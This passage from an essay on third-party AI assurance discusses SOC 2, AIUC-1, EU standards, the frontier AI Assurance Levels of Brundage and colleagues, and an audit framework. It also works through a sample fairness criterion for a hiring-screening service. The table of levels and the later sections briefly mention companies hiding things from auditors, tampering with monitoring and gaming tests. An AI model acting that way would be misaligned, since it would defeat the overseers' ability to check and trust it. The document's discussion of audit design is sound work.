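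Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 could fill two gaps, because SOC 2 supplies accountants' rules on evidence and independence, and AIUC-1 supplies tests of behaviour. The value to an employer will depend on whether customers get a detailed report, as with SOC 2, or only a certificate.

### European standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as suitable accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing these standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025.

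Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the parts of the EU AI Act it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The ISO standard mainly helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas the Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

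For the screening service, though, the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself. European standards could therefore supply the criteria on Hase's list without supplying an independent auditor. An employer could hire an auditor to check the provider's assessment against the same standard, and supporting such checks may be the standards' most useful role in assurance.

### Four levels for frontier AI

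None of these schemes gives readers a simple way to compare how deeply auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI companies. Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
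| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the hardware, and sites visited without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion |

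The sample conclusions show what auditors can establish with more access. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At level 3, they could rule out a secret training run above an agreed size. Level 4 is meant to convince readers who assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

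They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable straight away. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for AIUC.)

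The scale is useful because it requires auditors to disclose what they took on trust. At level 1 they accept most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. But a single number combines things that can vary independently. An auditor might have full access to a model for only three weeks, or spend a year reading documents with no access to the model. A report should therefore list the access, the duration and the untested assumptions separately, as well as the level. The word "limited" could also confuse accountants, who already use "limited assurance" for something else.

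The levels matter to the screening provider indirectly, through its LLM supplier. They were not designed for a company like the provider itself, which could hardly pay $300,000 to have one version examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one. Frontier developers have many versions of their models, including some adapted for particular customers. If the screening provider uses one of those, an employer may learn very little about that version from a level 2 audit of the supplier's public chatbot.

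Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. This would suit ordinary AI services at least as well as frontier models, and it takes almost no work to add to a report.

### A procedure tried on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer something cheaper and more practical. Their framework has four parts:

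- A table showing who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life.
- Interview questions for each group, from managers and developers to users and the people affected.
- A "maturity matrix", which rates both the work and its results against good practice.
- A template for the report, with recommendations.

For the screening service, the auditor might interview the provider's engineers, the employer's recruiters and some applicants, then compare what they say with the data and test results. The interviews would include applicants, whom Hase's three-party agreement usually leaves out.

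Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, and the framework helped them find problems specific to each system. They also learned that an assurance process has to be flexible and that its timing matters. This is more evidence than most proposals have, but the researchers applied their own framework, and they say larger and longer studies are still needed.

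Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a check of outcomes, usually after release, and "assurance" for broader work that also covers processes and helps the organisation improve. Accountants use these terms differently, which could cause trouble. Helping the organisation improve is valuable, but accountants keep consulting separate from assurance, so a standard would have to define where recommendations end and design work begins.

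### Who is fit to do the work

An assurance standard needs people who can apply its criteria. The American and Canadian accountants' institutes argue in a joint report that accountants are well placed to do so, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. The institutes have an obvious interest in saying this. They are right that accountants are well placed to handle evidence, independence and reporting, but most accountants would need specialists to judge attacks on an agent.

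Accreditation is one way for auditors to show competence. Sensiba has provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1. This is useful evidence that the scheme's owner considers the firm suitable, but the owner also needs enough auditors for its scheme to grow. Brundage and colleagues propose adding an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with different tiers and specialities, and an independent body, modelled on the PCAOB, that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. That body would do more for quality control than a training certificate because it would examine finished audits.

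Britain chose to start with the AI assurance profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, together worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, or less than £2 million per company on average. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

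The government planned to bring together a group of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires. These could later support professional certification. The group would also work out what information assurance firms need from their clients. Certification is little help to an auditor who can't see the labelling records, so a list of what clients should normally hand over could help a small audit firm a great deal.

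The department thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed barriers to AI adoption. That would mean growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The supply of experienced auditors seems unlikely to keep up, and a shortage would tempt firms to sell simple checklists. The plan may also change, since the government that published it left office in 2026.

### One criterion, written out

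The following invented criterion for the screening service illustrates a small part of a standard. It covers only sex, and other groups would need their own tests.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | "At every tested cutoff, the service must shortlist women at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men, and men at no less than 0.80 times the rate for women." |
| Test | "The auditor randomly selects 5,000 men and 5,000 women who applied for the same type of job in the last six months, at employers whose data the provider did not use for training. The auditor runs their applications at cutoffs that shortlist about 80%, 40% and 10% of the men." |
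| Evidence | "The auditor keeps the list of applications, every score, the calculation, and digital fingerprints of the model, prompts and settings. If more than 5% of applicants did not state their sex, the auditor gives no conclusion." |
| Threshold | "The service passes only if the results give at least 95% confidence, at each cutoff, that the true ratio is 0.80 or higher." |
| Validity | "Three months, or until the provider changes the model, prompts or settings, if that is sooner. The conclusion does not apply to an employer whose cutoff is outside the tested range." |

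The threshold takes some arithmetic. Let *m* be the share of men whom the service shortlists, *w* the share of women, and *n* the number of applicants of each sex. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio *w*/*m* is approximately:

*SE* = √((1 − *m*) / (*nm*) + (1 − *w*) / (*nw*))

If women have the lower rate, the service passes when:

(*w*/*m*) × *e*^(−1.645 × *SE*) ≥ 0.80

The measured ratio therefore has to be somewhat above 0.80. A stricter cutoff requires a larger margin, because fewer people pass and chance affects the ratio more.

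| Share of men shortlisted | Lowest measured ratio that passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.89 |

The report might then read:

"In our opinion, version 14 of the service met this criterion, in all material respects, when we tested it on 10 February 2027. At cutoffs that shortlisted 80%, 40% and 10% of the men, it shortlisted women at 0.98, 0.94 and 0.90 times the men's rate. We did not test whether the service chooses the most qualified applicants or how employers use its scores. This opinion lapses on 10 May 2027 or when the provider changes the model, prompts or settings, whichever comes first."

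If the provider retrains monthly, the audit opinion will apply for less than three weeks, until version 15 replaces version 14 on 1 March. The provider's change plan could require the same test for each later version.

Even with this narrow criterion, people will argue about who should bear the uncertainty. Suppose the true ratio at the strictest cutoff is 0.86, which is acceptable. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, the service would still fail at that cutoff about seven times in ten, and the provider could reasonably complain. With 20,000 of each, it would pass about three times in four, but the auditor would have to find 40,000 suitable applications.

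The opposite rule would fail a service only if the results gave 95% confidence that the ratio was below 0.80. Under that rule, with the smaller sample, a service with a true ratio of 0.75 would pass at the strictest cutoff about three times in four. A standard that specified only "a ratio of at least 0.80" would allow either rule, and providers would prefer the one that is easier to pass.

The criterion also fails the completeness requirement if used alone, because a service that chose applicants by lottery would pass it. It needs a second criterion, such as a minimum share of résumé pairs in which the service ranks the better-qualified applicant higher. The 0.80 figure comes from American guidelines that the government plans to withdraw, so the people who adopt it should give their own reasons for it.

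### Standardise now or wait

The main argument for a standard is that it lets people compare systems. Kim and colleagues point out that a one-off audit may find the same faults as a standard procedure, but it doesn't allow such comparisons or give organisations consistent expectations. Many organisations also lack the staff to design their own assurance process. A small employer that buys a screening service, for example, will not write its own statistical test and will probably accept whatever the provider sends.

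An assurance standard has to fix the measure as well as the report format, or comparisons between providers can be badly misleading. Suppose that, on identical forms, provider A reports a fairness ratio of 0.91 from a lenient cutoff and provider B reports 0.84 from a strict one. The ratio can fall sharply as the cutoff rises, so an employer who interviews only one applicant in ten, and therefore uses a strict cutoff, might choose provider A and get the less fair service.

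Setting a measure in a standard now might preserve a poor one. Participants in the 2020 session doubted that one audit framework could suit every case and preferred to work case by case. Tests for agents are newer still. If a standard lists known attacks, developers will train their agents to resist those, and an attack that isn't listed may still succeed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and to protect their tests from gaming. Giving auditors more freedom, however, makes their results harder to compare.

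A standard could also reward paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Documents are easy to check, so a standard written in a hurry will tend to ask for many of them. Kim and colleagues rely on the widely shared belief that good processes lead to better systems, but acknowledge that their framework does not establish this. If the belief is only partly true, a provider could spend its budget on policies, get an excellent rating, and have less money left for relabelling biased data.

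According to Sensiba, AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter to keep up with new abilities, research and incidents. Frequent updates make sense for attacks on agents, but two certificates issued six months apart may rest on different requirements. Each certificate should name the edition it is based on, and the publisher should explain what changed, as the screening provider should for its model.

Some parts of a standard can be settled sooner than others. Rules on independence, on keeping evidence and on what a report must disclose draw on decades of practice, so there is little reason to delay them. The same is true of simple measures such as selection ratios, as long as the standard specifies the cutoffs and how to treat uncertainty. Tests for deception or for attacks on agents should stay provisional. An auditor could run a small common set of these tests so that readers can compare services,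 and add new ones the developer has never seen.

Provisional tests also need a date by which someone must decide whether to keep them. The useful evidence for that decision would be cases where a service passed and later harmed people. Few providers now have a reason to report such cases to whoever writes the standard. Requiring these reports for certification would probably improve the tests more than another round of expert consultation.
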